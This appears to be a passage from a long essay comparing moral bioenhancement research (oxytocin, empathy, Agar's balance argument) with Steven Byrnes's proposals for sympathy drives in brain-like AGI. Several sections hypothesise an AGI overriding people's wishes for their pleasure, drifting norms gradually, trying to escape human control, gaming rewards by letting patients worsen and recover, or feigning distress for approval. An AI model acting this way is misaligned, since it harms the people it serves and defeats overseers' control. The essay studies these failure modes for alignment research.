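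Terris and colleagues think the experimental setting explains much of the disagreement. Experiments that find favouritism often make two groups compete, and oxytocin may intensify the rivalry. Several experiments without competition found that both groups benefited. De Dreu's dilemmas fit this explanation only loosely, because the Dutchman and the foreigner were not competing for the same place.

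De Dreu has since described his view in terms close to the weights in the example. In *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, Triki, Daughters and De Dreu (2022) give concern for one's own group and concern for outsiders separate values between −1 and 1. They argue that in people oxytocin mainly raises the value for one's own group. In one series of experiments, people in groups of three could pay into either of two funds. Both funds benefited the payer's group equally, but one also took money from a rival group. Those on oxytocin paid more into the harmless fund but no more or less into the harmful one. Some experiments have found increased concern for outsiders, but Triki and colleagues say this increase is rarely as large as the one for a person's own group.

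Terris and colleagues also ran their own experiment, using oxytocin that the body releases naturally. Some of the 399 participants came from existing groups, such as a Pentecostal church, and others were randomly assigned to a red or a blue team. The groups sang, marched, worshipped or played a game together, and the researchers took blood before and after. Oxytocin rose in about half of the participants. Everyone then divided $10 with a member of their own group and with an outsider, both in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where the other person has to accept any offer.

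| | Ultimatum offer to own group | Ultimatum offer to outsider | Dictator gift to own group | Dictator gift to outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin rose | $5.24 | $5.26 | $4.34 | $3.88 |
| Oxytocin did not rise | $5.29 | $4.98 | $4.21 | $3.72 |

People whose oxytocin rose showed no favouritism in the ultimatum game, and Terris and colleagues attribute this to the need to take the other person's perspective. But a selfish player also has a reason to be generous in that game, because the other player may reject a stingy offer. The dictator game is the better test of concern, and there the favouritism was almost the same in both rows, at 46 and 49 cents. The researchers also did not choose whose oxytocin would rise, so the people who responded to 15 minutes of marching or hymns may have been friendlier to begin with.

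Outsiders also don't always start with the lower weight. Neuroscience News' *Oxytocin and Social Norms Reduce Xenophobia* describes an experiment in which participants received 50 euros and could give up to one euro to each of a series of needy people, some local and some refugees. Without a dose of oxytocin, they gave about 20% more to the refugees, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps the refugees seemed to need it more, or perhaps the participants thought it was the decent thing to do.

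### Groups in competition

Greater concern for one's own side can hurt outsiders even without any hatred of them. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* (Zhang, Gross and colleagues, 2019), 480 men played a game that pitted three attackers against three defenders. In each round, every man received 20 units and decided how much to contribute to his group's fund. If the attackers' fund was larger, they took everything the defenders had left. For example, if each attacker contributed 10 units and each defender 8, the attackers won by 30 to 24 and split the defenders' remaining 36 units. Each attacker then finished with 22 units and each defender with none. If the defenders had also contributed 10 each, the attack would have failed and all six men would have kept 10 units.

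Attackers given oxytocin won 24.8% of the time, hardly less than the 26.6% for those on the placebo, even though they paid less into their fund and more of them paid nothing. They had become better at following how the defenders had played, attacking together when the defence looked weak and saving their money when it looked strong. A researcher who measured only spending on aggression would have judged that the hormone had succeeded in making attackers more peaceful, although defenders lost their money about as often.

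In a study from May 2026, Charlotte Debras, Adrian Jaeggi and colleagues organised football tournaments with the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, and measured natural oxytocin in the players' urine before and after matches. AlphaGalileo's *Oxytocin Linked to Group Competition* reports that it rose most after matches against familiar rivals, least after matches against Tsimane' teams from other communities, and by an amount in between after matches against teams who were not Tsimane'. It rose in men but not in women, many of whom were breastfeeding and so already had high levels. The researchers could not tell whether the hormone was helping players bond with teammates or compete with opponents, since football requires both.

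The evidence suggests that oxytocin often strengthens concern for one's own group more than concern for outsiders, especially when groups compete. The evidence that it makes people hate outsiders is much weaker. A government that wanted its citizens to care about distant strangers would have little reason to choose oxytocin.

### Does more empathy feed prejudice?

John Harris raised this worry about empathy in general. In a debate with Savulescu, quoted in *Moral Bioenhancement, Social Biases, and the Regulation of Empathy* (Ray and Gallegos de Castillo, 2017), he feared that enhancement would make us help those near to us "at the expense of those further away". He thinks people need more imagination and more skill at extending the feelings they already have to the rest of the world.

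If a drug multiplied all of a person's concern equally, the woman in the example would never abandon a stranger she had been helping to do a friend a smaller favour. Harris's worry applies only to a drug that increases concern for friends alone. Present evidence suggests that oxytocin does roughly this, so he may well be right about oxytocin, the most studied candidate, and wrong about other drugs.

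Ray and Gallegos de Castillo argue that a drug that strengthens feeling leaves in place the prejudiced beliefs behind it. Their argument applies even to a drug that raises empathy for everyone. They describe a 2002 experiment in which white jurors, asked to put themselves in a defendant's shoes, felt less empathy for black defendants than for white ones and gave them harsher punishments for similar crimes.

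Strengthening empathy without widening it can make treatment less equal even when everyone benefits. Suppose a juror would sentence anyone to ten years if he felt no empathy, but his empathy takes two years off for a white defendant and one for a black defendant. The sentences are eight and nine years. If a drug doubles his empathy, they become six and eight. Both defendants are better off, but the black defendant now serves two years longer than the white one for the same crime, instead of one. The drug has reduced suffering, which is an improvement if that is all we want, but it has made their treatment less equal.

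Bloom's case against empathy concerns attention as much as group loyalty. He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark, and he would rather rely on compassion guided by reason. The woman on Prinz's waiting list is an example. The patients ahead of her need not belong to a disliked group to be overlooked. Readers know her story but not theirs, so in effect her weight is 1 and theirs is close to 0. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says he thinks the main truth in Bloom's book is about trade-offs. Someone too eager to make a friend feel better now may harm a third person or leave the friend worse off later.

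Prinz goes further and doubts that morality needs empathy. In his view, people can condemn cruelty out of anger or guilt without sharing the victim's feelings, and empathy is too easily swayed by who is close, attractive or similar to us. But anger is no more impartial, and people are often angriest on behalf of their own group. A drug that raised anger instead of empathy would have the same problem of narrow concern.

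Persson and Savulescu agree that empathy is biased, writing that people empathise with a few others "based on their proximity and similarity to us". They propose strengthening the sense of justice as well as empathy. Savulescu is also not committed to increasing empathy for its own sake, since he told Harris that science might show that we need less.

Ray and Gallegos de Castillo reply that judgements of justice are vulnerable to the same biases, again citing the jurors. The jurors thought their sentences were just, so a stronger desire for justice would make such jurors more determined to impose them. Still, a sense of justice has one advantage over empathy, because people can argue with it. Someone who wants to be fair can ask himself whether he would give the same sentence to a white man, and may be ashamed of the answer. A stronger desire for fairness would help people who are willing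 to ask this, but would do little for those who think the two defendants really are different.

A better remedy might be to change the weights directly. Douglas's proposal to weaken racial aversion would do this by moving the enemy's weight from −0.1 towards zero while leaving the strength unchanged. There is a little evidence that drugs could do it. Ray and Gallegos de Castillo cite a suggestion by Levy and colleagues that propranolol, a common treatment for high blood pressure, may help some people to ignore emotions that distort their judgement, including racial bias. However, removing a man's aversion to foreigners doesn't make him care what happens to them.

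Hardly anyone wants all the weights to be equal either. Ray and Gallegos de Castillo accept that some partiality towards family and close friends is morally appropriate. They doubt that a drug that evened out people's empathy would leave the right amount of partiality, and philosophers don't agree on what that amount is.

### Whom would an AGI count?

In Byrnes's circuit, w sets only the strength of the AGI's concern. The scope of that concern depends on whether the AGI thinks of someone as a person, on the friend-or-enemy setting, and on how important that person seems. If the AGI doesn't recognise someone as a person, the circuit produces no reward for that person's happiness, however large w is.

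*Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to respond to someone who is suffering. An AGI that ran a hospital might show all five:

- It might never think about a patient who makes no complaints.
- It might think about a patient only as an infection to clear or a bed to fill.
- It might class a patient who threatens to sue as an enemy.
- It might regard a patient as unimportant.
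- It might believe that a patient in pain was comfortable.

These mistakes would be a problem even if they were honest, but Byrnes thinks people often make them because it suits them. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and deciding that the person is an enemy, or hardly a person, brings relief. A larger w increases that relief, so strengthening sympathy could narrow its scope. This cannot happen in the example of the woman, because her weights stay fixed.

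Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever do pay attention to a suffering friend. He thinks they do so partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion, which is Approval Reward. Love also helps, as does anxiety, which keeps people's attention on a problem even when they would rather think about something else. If programmers raised only Sympathy Reward, the hospital's AGI would have a stronger motive to overlook its patients, with no increase in the motives that counter it.

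An AGI might care about people, and not mainly about other AGIs, even though it would differ greatly from people. People care less about animals the more those animals differ from them, but similarity may not be what matters. A sheepdog can become attached to sheep, and programmers could make the AGI's detectors respond to human faces and voices whatever the AGI itself was like. The more serious difficulty is that an AGI might seldom meet a face or a voice. If it set hospital budgets for a whole country, it would know most patients only as numbers in a table, which would not set off a face detector. It would have to learn to think of the numbers as people, which humans are notoriously bad at doing.

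### Teddy bears, chatbots and bees

The opposite mistake is to care about things that have no welfare. Byrnes's deliberately silly example is an AGI that spends resources on the happiness of teddy bears. He also gives the real case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Byrnes considers this sympathy misplaced, but declines to say whether the same is true of campaigns for insect welfare.

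If an AGI gave every chatbot conversation one hundredth of the weight of a human being, a trillion conversations would count for as much as ten billion people, more than the world's population. Making the AGI's concern stronger would not correct this, since its concern for people and chatbots would increase equally.

Over-extended sympathy is also easy to exploit. *Social drives 1* points out that if you care about my feelings, I can influence you through the feelings I have or pretend to have. A company could train its chatbot to sound heartbroken whenever an AGI was about to switch it off. The stronger the AGI's sympathy, the more effective this would be.

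A brain-like AGI keeps learning, so the boundary of its concern will not stay where the programmers put it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes people who think of bees as little machines but come to care about them after reading a blog post or after their friends start to care. Learning can also narrow concern, since an AGI that wanted its friends' approval might pick up their contempt for some group of people as easily as their fondness for bees.

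Byrnes is inclined to tune the AGI to care about people and not about animals, though he calls this a gut feeling and does not argue for it at length. Animals would then do well to the extent that people wanted them to, and he says that people mostly do want this "when it's costless". This is a large qualification, since most of the harm people do to animals comes from farming, where treating them better costs money. An AGI that cared only about human wishes would presumably keep the farms running for as long as people wanted cheap meat. But an AGI that also cared much about animals for their own sake might override people on many matters, and with billions of chickens, it would not need to care much about each one.

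Even the category "people" has unclear boundaries. Byrnes hopes that people who want to become uploads, minds that run on computers, will be able to. An AGI whose idea of a person depended on faces, voices and footsteps might stop caring about them once they uploaded. If the programmers broadened that idea to include uploads, it could easily include chatbots as well.

### An AGI without enemies

If programmers fixed the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", the AGI would never want anyone to suffer. In the example, the enemy's weight could not fall below zero, so the programmers could quadruple the strength without making revenge worthwhile. Byrnes has long favoured such omissions. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* he suggests leaving out schadenfreude, rage and the lust for power.

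Another reason to fix the setting is that it is unstable in people. Byrnes guesses, in the comments on *Social drives 1*, that it can change within a second or two as attention moves. Someone who says that Genghis Khan killed a catastrophic number of people but was a talented leader may regard him as an enemy in the first half of the sentence and a friend in the second. An AGI that controlled weapons should not have feelings that change so quickly.

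But an AGI with no enemies and no spite could still harm a stranger to help a friend. Suppose it gives the friend a weight of 1.0 and the stranger 0.2, and it can take an action that helps the friend by 0.4 and hurts the stranger by 1. The action is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the AGI, less than the 0.3 needed for it to act, so it does nothing. If the programmers double the strength of its concern, the value rises to 0.4 and the AGI acts, although the stranger loses 2.5 times what the friend gains. Fixing the setting at "friend" doesn't prevent this, because the AGI might still regard some friends as far more important than others.

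A fixed setting would also make the AGI enjoy the pleasures of cruel people. If ten boys laugh at a classmate, and each boy's pleasure counts as 0.2 and the victim's misery as −1, the total is +1. A human bystander who liked the victim would probably turn against the boys and find their laughter unpleasant, which the AGI could not do. It might still step in if it foresaw how long the victim would be miserable, or if people it admired disapproved of bullying, but its sympathy alone would lead it to side with the boys.

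An AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in the playground, and might take the laughter for friendly teasing and the victim for a willing participant. This objection to leaving spite out is weaker if the programmers use interpretability to label the AGI's concepts, as Byrnes leans towards doing. The AGI can then learn about spite by watching people, much as a doctor can recognise an illness without having had it. However, Byrnes is not sure whether his favoured route to an honest AGI, in which it comes to take pride in traits it already enjoys, would require it to have human-like emotions. If it would, leaving spite out becomes riskier again.

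### Drawing the boundary

Neither a patient who takes oxytocin nor his doctor can choose which people it makes him favour, but an AGI's programmers would have to decide, at least at first, whose faces and voices set off the detector and whose approval the AGI wants. Byrnes considers it an advantage that programmers could choose whom the AGI admires, unlike parents, who can't stop their teenagers from admiring terrible people. The same control would let a government build an AGI that cared five times as much about its own citizens as about foreigners, without writing any hostility into the code. The AGI might seem perfectly kind to everyone who tested it.

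The programmers would also have to decide whether to let the AGI move the boundary later. This is a case of what Byrnes calls the value drift dilemma. If they lock in present values, they rule out moral progress and leave the AGI with rules that may stop working as the world changes. If they don't, they can't predict what it will come to want. He finds both options unacceptable. Slaveholders who fixed the boundary in 1800 would have left out the people they enslaved, and we may be leaving someone out now. But an AGI free to correct our mistake could also decide that humans no longer belonged inside the boundary.

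## Raising one moral trait without the others

Someone could care about the right people, each to the right degree, and still make terrible decisions, because moral judgement takes more than concern. The philosopher Nicholas Agar expects moral bioenhancement to make people's moral judgement worse, because a drug would probably strengthen one part of their moral thinking and leave the rest unchanged.

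### Agar's argument from balance

Agar (2015), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, has no objection to the goal. He can imagine treatments that remodel our minds to resemble that of an environmentalist such as Rachel Carson, and he thinks this might help us deal with climate change. But he doubts that any pill will produce better moral judgements directly. It would have to act on the ingredients of judgement, and his argument is about what happens when it acts on only some of them:

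1. Sound moral judgement depends on several capacities, and on the balance between them more than on the level of each.
2. Normal people have a workable balance.
3. Drugs and genetic changes will strengthen some of these capacities and leave others much as they were.
4. So a treatment that greatly changes a normal person will upset the balance, and that person will probably judge worse.

Drake (2016), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, finds four such capacities in Agar's discussion: broad empathy, deep empathy, moral reasoning and moral commitment. Broad empathy extends to a wide range of beings, while deep empathy is strong empathy for the few we know well. Moral commitment is the ability to act on one's own judgements. On this view, more empathy might benefit a psychopath by bringing him closer to the normal balance, but it would make someone with a normal amount worse.

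Agar imagines a mother who steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it to pay for a better education for her child. The mother is right that parents should give their own children special consideration, but wrong to let this outweigh the claims of the patients, who can suffer as much as her child can. Agar also imagines doctors who perform painful experiments on their own children. They presumably make the opposite mistake, giving so much weight to the many children they might cure that they no longer give their own children special consideration.

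Agar's *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe* (2014) applies the argument to the threats that worry Persson and Savulescu, and predicts that moral bioenhancement would probably make them worse. Utilitarianism can seem to demand enormous sacrifices whenever even more people would benefit, and in one of Agar's examples, an enhanced person would allow hundreds of millions of deaths. A normal person who reached that conclusion would probably suspect a mistake, and would in any case be too horrified to act on it. Someone with stronger reasoning and commitment, but no more horror than before, might act on it. Agar thinks sustained reflection is safer because it doesn't usually strengthen one part of our thinking at the expense of the others.

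The evidence on drugs fits the third premise fairly well. Oxytocin made people more trusting but not more trustworthy, and citalopram made people more averse to causing pain but did not make them give a stranger's pain more weight relative to their own. The conclusion is much less secure. Agar calls moral worsening "almost inevitable", but the experiments don't show that the volunteers made worse moral judgments overall.

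### Whether normal judgement deserves its authority

Agar defends normal people as a reference point because they can understand moral arguments and act on the conclusions. Drake points out that the terrorists in one of Agar's examples can do both exceptionally well. Any danger they pose must therefore come from an imbalance, so Drake concentrates on that part of the argument.

Drake objects that Agar recognises only three levels of each capacity: too little, normal and too much. Empathy varies continuously, and the normal range covers the whole middle of a bell curve, so many people could have more empathy and still be normal. Women have more empathy than men on average, and Drake cites a study by Willer, Wimer and Owens that attributes men's lower rates of charitable giving to this difference. If a drug raised an average man's empathy to the average woman's level, he might give more to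 charity, and it is hard to see why his judgement would suffer.

Drake thinks even extreme empathy can be a strength. He borrows the example of Archbishop Desmond Tutu from the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who credits Tutu with "super-empathy". When Tutu chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation hearings, he struggled not to cry out as victims testified. He also felt for the white guards and officers, and thought they deserved a chance to show remorse.

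These examples show that high empathy is compatible with good judgement, but neither shows the effect of empathy alone. Tutu had spent decades as a priest learning how to act on his feelings, and women differ from men in upbringing as well as in empathy. Agar's prediction concerns people whose empathy rises sharply while their other traits stay the same, and no treatment has yet produced such a person. Drake's reply is most convincing for small changes. Persson and Savulescu hope for large ones, so Agar could be wrong about the average man and still be right about the treatment they have in mind.

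Drake also objects that normal judgement isn't good enough to be the standard. He imagines a parent with $160,000 whose child can go to MIT for $40,000 a year or to Pennsylvania State University for $30,000. The cheaper choice would save $40,000 over four years, enough to vaccinate 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa against measles, polio and other diseases at $14.21 each. The parent chooses MIT. People make decisions like this every day and nobody thinks they are monsters, yet the mother who stole the dialysis machine probably did far less harm. Agar defends normal judgement by appealing to strongly felt intuitions, but Drake replies that this is circular because the dispute is about whether normal intuitions can be trusted.

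*Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe* quotes a remark in which Persson and Savulescu call normal morality "far from good enough" and find it incredible that Agar uses Joseph Stalin as his example of a morally normal person.

Still, raising one trait can make a bad balance worse. If parents already give their own children too much weight, a drug that increased deep empathy would make them more determined to pay for MIT, while one that increased broad empathy might lead them to spend some of the money on the vaccines. Drake concludes only that parents could give at least somewhat more weight to other people's children without judging worse. He does not argue that moral bioenhancement is safe or desirable.

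### Sympathy with nothing to restrain it

A brain-like AGI would have no normal balance of drives to upset. Its programmers could raise several drives together, which no existing drug can do with human capacities, but they would have to work out the right balance themselves. Byrnes argues that sympathy without anything to balance it would be disastrous.

According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Sympathy Reward leads, to a first approximation, to a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, but not to a desire for them to live as they choose. A superintelligence with only the first desire might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill us all and fill the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical substance that only experiences pleasure. Byrnes says this isn't the worst possible future, but he wants one in which people who would like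 to keep living a normal life can.

Humans feel a weaker version of the same pull. *Social drives 1* gives the example of slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes. Sympathy gives us a reason to step in when someone is struggling, even if they find the struggle meaningful. Byrnes thinks it once gave people a reason to perform lobotomies. It also gives us some reason to force unhappy people into an Experience Machine, an imaginary device that would fill their lives with pleasant illusions.

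Byrnes thinks most people wouldn't do these things now because Approval Reward usually outweighs sympathy. Someone who thinks of drugging a friend's drink can easily imagine how the friend would react if they found out. Over time, the wish for approval also grows into pride in being a person who respects what others want. Byrnes considers Approval Reward essential for an AGI, though he finds its effects harder to predict than those of sympathy, and the effects of the two together harder still. It is a separate question whether approval could restrain a machine far more powerful than the people whose approval it wanted.

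In both Byrnes's problem and Agar's, a motive that is good in itself does harm because nothing restrains it. But Agar expects enhanced people to reason badly about what is right, whereas the AGI with the heroin drips might make no mistake in its reasoning. It could know that everyone objected and understand exactly why, but their objections would matter to it only if they made somebody unhappy. Making the AGI more intelligent would not solve this problem and would make the drips more effective.

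### A setting between too little and too much

In Byrnes's dialogue, the optimist argues that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward must work. The pessimist replies that this argument isn't conclusive and is of little use to programmers who don't know the right setting.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the argument proves. Suppose that an AGI can help people in a way that respects their wishes, which yields 5 units of pleasure and 10 of respect. Or it can override their wishes for the sake of their happiness, which yields 9 units of pleasure and none of respect. Respect has a weight of 1, and w is the weight on pleasure. The AGI overrides people only if

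9w > 5w + 10

which means that w must exceed 2.5.

The AGI could also do nothing, which gives people no pleasure but keeps the 10 units of respect. If either kind of help takes effort that the AGI counts as a loss of 2, it will help respectfully only when 5w is more than 2, so w must exceed 0.4. In this example the optimist is right, because any w between 0.4 and 2.5 produces an AGI that helps people and respects them.

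Now suppose that the AGI becomes much more powerful and learns to alter brains directly, so that overriding people yields 105 units of pleasure instead of 9. It will prefer overriding people to respectful help whenever 105w > 5w + 10, which is true for any w above 0.1. If programmers had set w to 1, the AGI would have respected people in every earlier test, because respectful help scored 15 and overriding scored 9. With the same w, overriding now scores 105, so the AGI will prefer it.

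Greater power might also make helping easier. If the effort required falls from 2 to 0.2, the AGI starts to help when w reaches 0.04.

| | Helps respectfully when w exceeds | Overrides people when w exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| AGI with modest power | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| AGI with great power | 0.04 | 0.1 |

A usable range still exists, but it doesn't overlap with the old one, so no fixed setting works both before and after. If the effort had stayed at 2, there would be no usable range, and the AGI would go straight from doing nothing to overriding people as w rose.

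As the AGI's power grows, the respect at stake might also grow, since altering everyone's brain is a greater violation than drugging one drink. That respect would have to rise from 10 units to 250 to keep the threshold at 2.5, because the extra pleasure from overriding people has risen from 4 to 100. Programmers could also cap the reward so that ecstasy counted for no more than ordinary contentment. This would help unless the AGI could get round the cap by creating billions more contented beings. Without such safeguards, a setting that is safe in testing may become unsafe once the AGI has more options.

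Byrnes's pessimist also worries that, even without any increase in power, an AGI that wanted both to maximise pleasure and to follow social norms might gradually change the norms. In the original example, overriding people gains 4 units of pleasure and loses 10 of respect. Suppose the AGI instead does this in a hundred small steps, losing only 0.01 units of respect each time. The total loss is 1 unit, so the AGI will take those steps whenever w exceeds 0.25. An AGI with a w of 1 would refuse to override people all at once but would do so gradually.

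The optimist answers that an intelligent machine would notice where the steps led. If it cared about respecting people, it would count the total loss of 10 and refuse to begin. The optimist adds that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead. The pessimist suspects that the machine's wish to behave well now might still outweigh its concern about the distant result. Byrnes now thinks the pessimist was wrong to call this problem unsolvable in principle, but he accepts that a real AGI could fail this way.

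His best evidence that a balance is possible comes from people, who have both drives and don't force one another into Experience Machines. However, no one has ever had the option worth 105, so people's balance may be safe, or they may only have lacked the means to act on an unsafe one.

Similar doubts apply to the AGI that Byrnes would most like to build, which would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found. It would have to care about the future enough to concentrate on what matters, but not so much that it would try to escape human control and deal with the dangers itself. Byrnes tentatively believes this balance is possible because some humans seem to have found it, although those humans could not have taken over the world if they had tried.

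### Distress and concern

Strong sympathy can also lead people to do too little. When we see someone suffer, we may feel personal distress, a discomfort that makes us want relief for ourselves. We may also feel sympathy, which psychologists in this field usually call empathic concern, and want the other person to feel better. Both feelings can lead us to help, so it is hard to tell them apart by watching who helps.

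Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, hypothesize that empathic concern produces an altruistic motive. Psychologists had long assumed that people ultimately help others for their own benefit. Batson tested the hypothesis by offering people an easy escape. Those who only want relief from their own distress should take it, while those who want the victim to feel better gain nothing by leaving.

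In the best-known experiment, from 1981, Batson's team had 44 students watch a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks. Some had to watch only the first two of ten rounds, while the others expected to watch them all. The team also led half the students to believe that Elaine was very similar to them, which tends to increase concern. All the students could then volunteer to take her place. Among those who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64% volunteered if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did if they could leave. Among those who thought she was similar, 82% volunteered when escape was difficult and 91% when it was easy.

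These percentages are rough because each group had only 11 students, but later experiments support the pattern. In-Mind's *Altruism* reports more than half a dozen experiments with this design, in which people with little empathic concern consistently helped less when they could easily escape. People with strong concern tended to help even then.

Critics pointed out that leaving the room may not be much of an escape, because someone who cares about Elaine will keep thinking about her. That would follow if Byrnes is right that the mere thought of a friend's suffering is punishing. Later experiments also varied how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds, and those who felt concern still tended to help. Human concern therefore seems to involve more than a wish for relief, though a student giving up a few minutes for a stranger is very different from a nurse looking after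 dying patients for years.

In 2014, Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues tested whether training could change how people respond to suffering. One group of volunteers practised empathy by sharing other people's painful feelings, then practised compassion by cultivating warmth and goodwill towards them. A control group did memory training. The empathy training made the volunteers feel worse when they watched videos of people suffering. The compassion training reversed this, and they reported more positive feelings while watching such videos.

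This suggests that "more empathy" could describe two treatments with opposite effects on the recipient. A drug that imitated the first kind of training might make people miserable, while one that imitated the second might make it easier to stay near someone in pain. But everyone in the group learned empathy first and compassion second, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to the videos. The volunteers' feelings also don't prove that they would help others more, since a person who feels warm and peaceful while watching someone suffer may feel no urgency to help.

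### Why carers sometimes need to feel less

Ray and Gallegos de Castillo base their second objection to moral bioenhancement on how people limit their empathy. The psychologist Martin Hoffman describes "empathic over-arousal", in which another person's pain becomes so upsetting that attention shifts to one's own distress. People then look away, harden themselves or think of the sufferer as less than fully human, often involuntarily. Ray and Gallegos de Castillo argue that these reactions, though they sound like moral failures, also preserve our ability to care, because someone who felt every patient's pain in full would soon be unable to care about the next patient.

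The main evidence cited comes from health care. Doctors with more empathy communicate better with patients and diagnose them more accurately, and patients who trust their doctors are more likely to follow the treatment. But continuous exposure to pain uses up attention that doctors need for clinical work. It can also lead to compassion fatigue, with exhaustion, detachment and a feeling of achieving little. Vaes and Muratore found that health workers who often dealt with suffering patients were less likely to burn out if they thought of the patients' emotions in basic terms, such as fear, rather than as more uniquely human emotions. Some researchers therefore advise doctors to take breaks from emotional situations, and even to think of a patient as an object during a procedure that empathy would disrupt.

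Ray and Gallegos de Castillo fear that a drug would force people to feel empathy when they would normally, and rightly, suppress it. This is a conjecture, since they cite no experiment in which a drug did so. If a drug left the mechanisms that suppress empathy intact, it might trigger them sooner, and a nurse who now becomes numb after ten distressing patients might become numb after five. If it overpowered those mechanisms, she would keep feeling her patients' distress until she burned out. A drug that increased warmth without increasing distress might avoid both outcomes, but researchers would have to test for this specifically, because a questionnaire on "empathy" could easily fail to distinguish the two.

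They also argue that much of the problem lies outside the individual. Time pressure, lack of sleep and a climate of intimidation wear down doctors' empathy, and a drug would change none of them. It might even make hospitals less willing to hire more staff.

An AGI wouldn't need sleep, and it might have enough attention to consider a patient's feelings while performing surgery. It might therefore avoid the compassion fatigue that humans get from lost sleep and divided attention. But an AGI that learned from reward could still learn to avoid whatever lowered its reward.

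### When looking away pays better than helping

Strengthening an AGI's sympathy increases the reward both for helping and for looking away, so the result depends on how well each response works and how much the AGI must give up to do it.

Suppose that thinking about a patient's pain lowers an AGI's reward by 10w, where w is how much the AGI cares about the patient. Treating the patient would relieve 90% of the pain but take effort that lowers reward by 6, for a net gain of 9w − 6. Looking away lowers reward by only 1, but it removes only half of the unpleasant thoughts because reminders keep coming, so the net gain is 5w − 1. If w is below 0.2, the AGI cares too little to do either. It looks away if w is between 0.2 and 1.25, and treats the patient if w is above 1.25. If programmers raised w from 0.1 to 1, the AGI would care ten times as much about the patient, but it would only switch from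 doing nothing to looking away, and the patient would be no better off.

A patient whose illness is hard to treat is worse off. If treatment relieves only 30% of the pain, it is worth 3w − 6, while looking away is still worth 5w − 1. Looking away is better at every strength of the drive, and its advantage grows as w rises. Stronger sympathy leads the AGI to help only if helping relieves a larger share of its distress than looking away does, and if the drive is strong enough for that difference to outweigh the extra effort.

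This may be part of why Batson's students helped. Taking Elaine's place would have spared her all the remaining shocks, while leaving the room would not have stopped a student who cared about her from thinking about her. A doctor with incurable patients can do less to help. Hoffman finds that people are less prone to compassion fatigue when they can help the sufferer, and that love or a clear duty can keep people helping at levels of empathy that would otherwise drive them away.

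Programmers could imitate this sense of duty by making it unpleasant to look away, for instance through Approval Reward. Suppose the AGI expects disapproval, worth −12, if it neglects the patient who is hard to treat. Looking away is then worth 5w − 13, and the AGI helps when w is between 2 and 3.5. Above 3.5 it looks away again, because the relief it gets from not attending to the patient's suffering outweighs the disapproval. So programmers who strengthened sympathy would also have to strengthen whatever kept the AGI's attention on the patient.

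Approval has drawbacks of its own. *Social drives 1* discusses what the blogger Jai calls the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics, the tendency to blame people who improve a problem without completely solving it, but not people who never got involved. Byrnes suggests that we learn to judge how sympathetic people are by watching them with someone who is suffering. We credit a woman who sobs on live television because she couldn't do more, and criticize one who calmly does some good and then leaves. An AGI with strong Approval Reward might learn to avoid patients it couldn't cure, or to make a show of distress over them.

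A more radical remedy would be to reward the AGI when people feel good and never punish it when they feel bad. Looking away would then bring no relief, but the AGI would still have a reason to spend its time with cheerful patients. The programmers could instead reward it for every improvement in a patient's condition, but then it could earn reward repeatedly by letting a patient get worse and making him better again. Punishing it for each decline would remove that incentive, but it would also give the AGI a reason to look away whenever a patient was getting worse.

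## What happened when empathy was raised in artificial agents

The AGI that looks away from its patients is a hypothetical example with invented numbers, but researchers have strengthened something like empathy in much simpler machines and recorded how those machines then behaved.

The experiments changed different things. A machine can sound empathic, as a chatbot does when it tells a user how sorry it is, and it can predict what people feel. It can also be motivated by what they feel, so that it gives something up to make them feel better, and only this motivation would make an AGI care about anyone.

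### Agents that profit from each other's success

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The simplest way to make it care about another agent is to add some of the other's reward to its own:

total reward = own reward + w × other's reward

An agent with a w of 0 is selfish, and an agent with a w of 1 values the other's reward as much as its own.

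Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave agents a more elaborate version. One of their games, Cleanup, has an orchard where apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does best if the others clean. The value that an agent tries to increase is

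(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α measures selfishness and ρ controls fairness. When ρ is 1, this is a plain weighted sum, and lower values penalise unequal outcomes. Suppose that α is 0.5 and an agent can either take 10 apples and leave none, or arrange for both agents to have 4. With a ρ of 1 these outcomes are worth 5 and 4, so the agent takes everything. With a ρ of 0.5 they are worth 2.5 and 4, so it shares.

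Agents that were altruistic and also disliked inequality earned more in total, and divided it more equally, than selfish agents or agents that only disliked inequality. Altruism seemed to get them to contribute to the common good, and fairness seemed to make the contributions mutual. This modestly supports Persson and Savulescu's view that altruism needs to be combined with a sense of justice, though the evidence comes only from agents picking apples.

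Wei's agents always knew exactly how much the others had earned. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual social terms all depend on seeing other agents' rewards, and looks for an alternative. It also distinguishes two ways programmers can use such a term. They can add it to the reward, which changes what the agent learns to expect from each situation, or they can use it only to decide which actions to reinforce, which leaves the reward and the expectations unchanged. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward is of the first kind, so it would shape everything a brain-like AGI learned to value.

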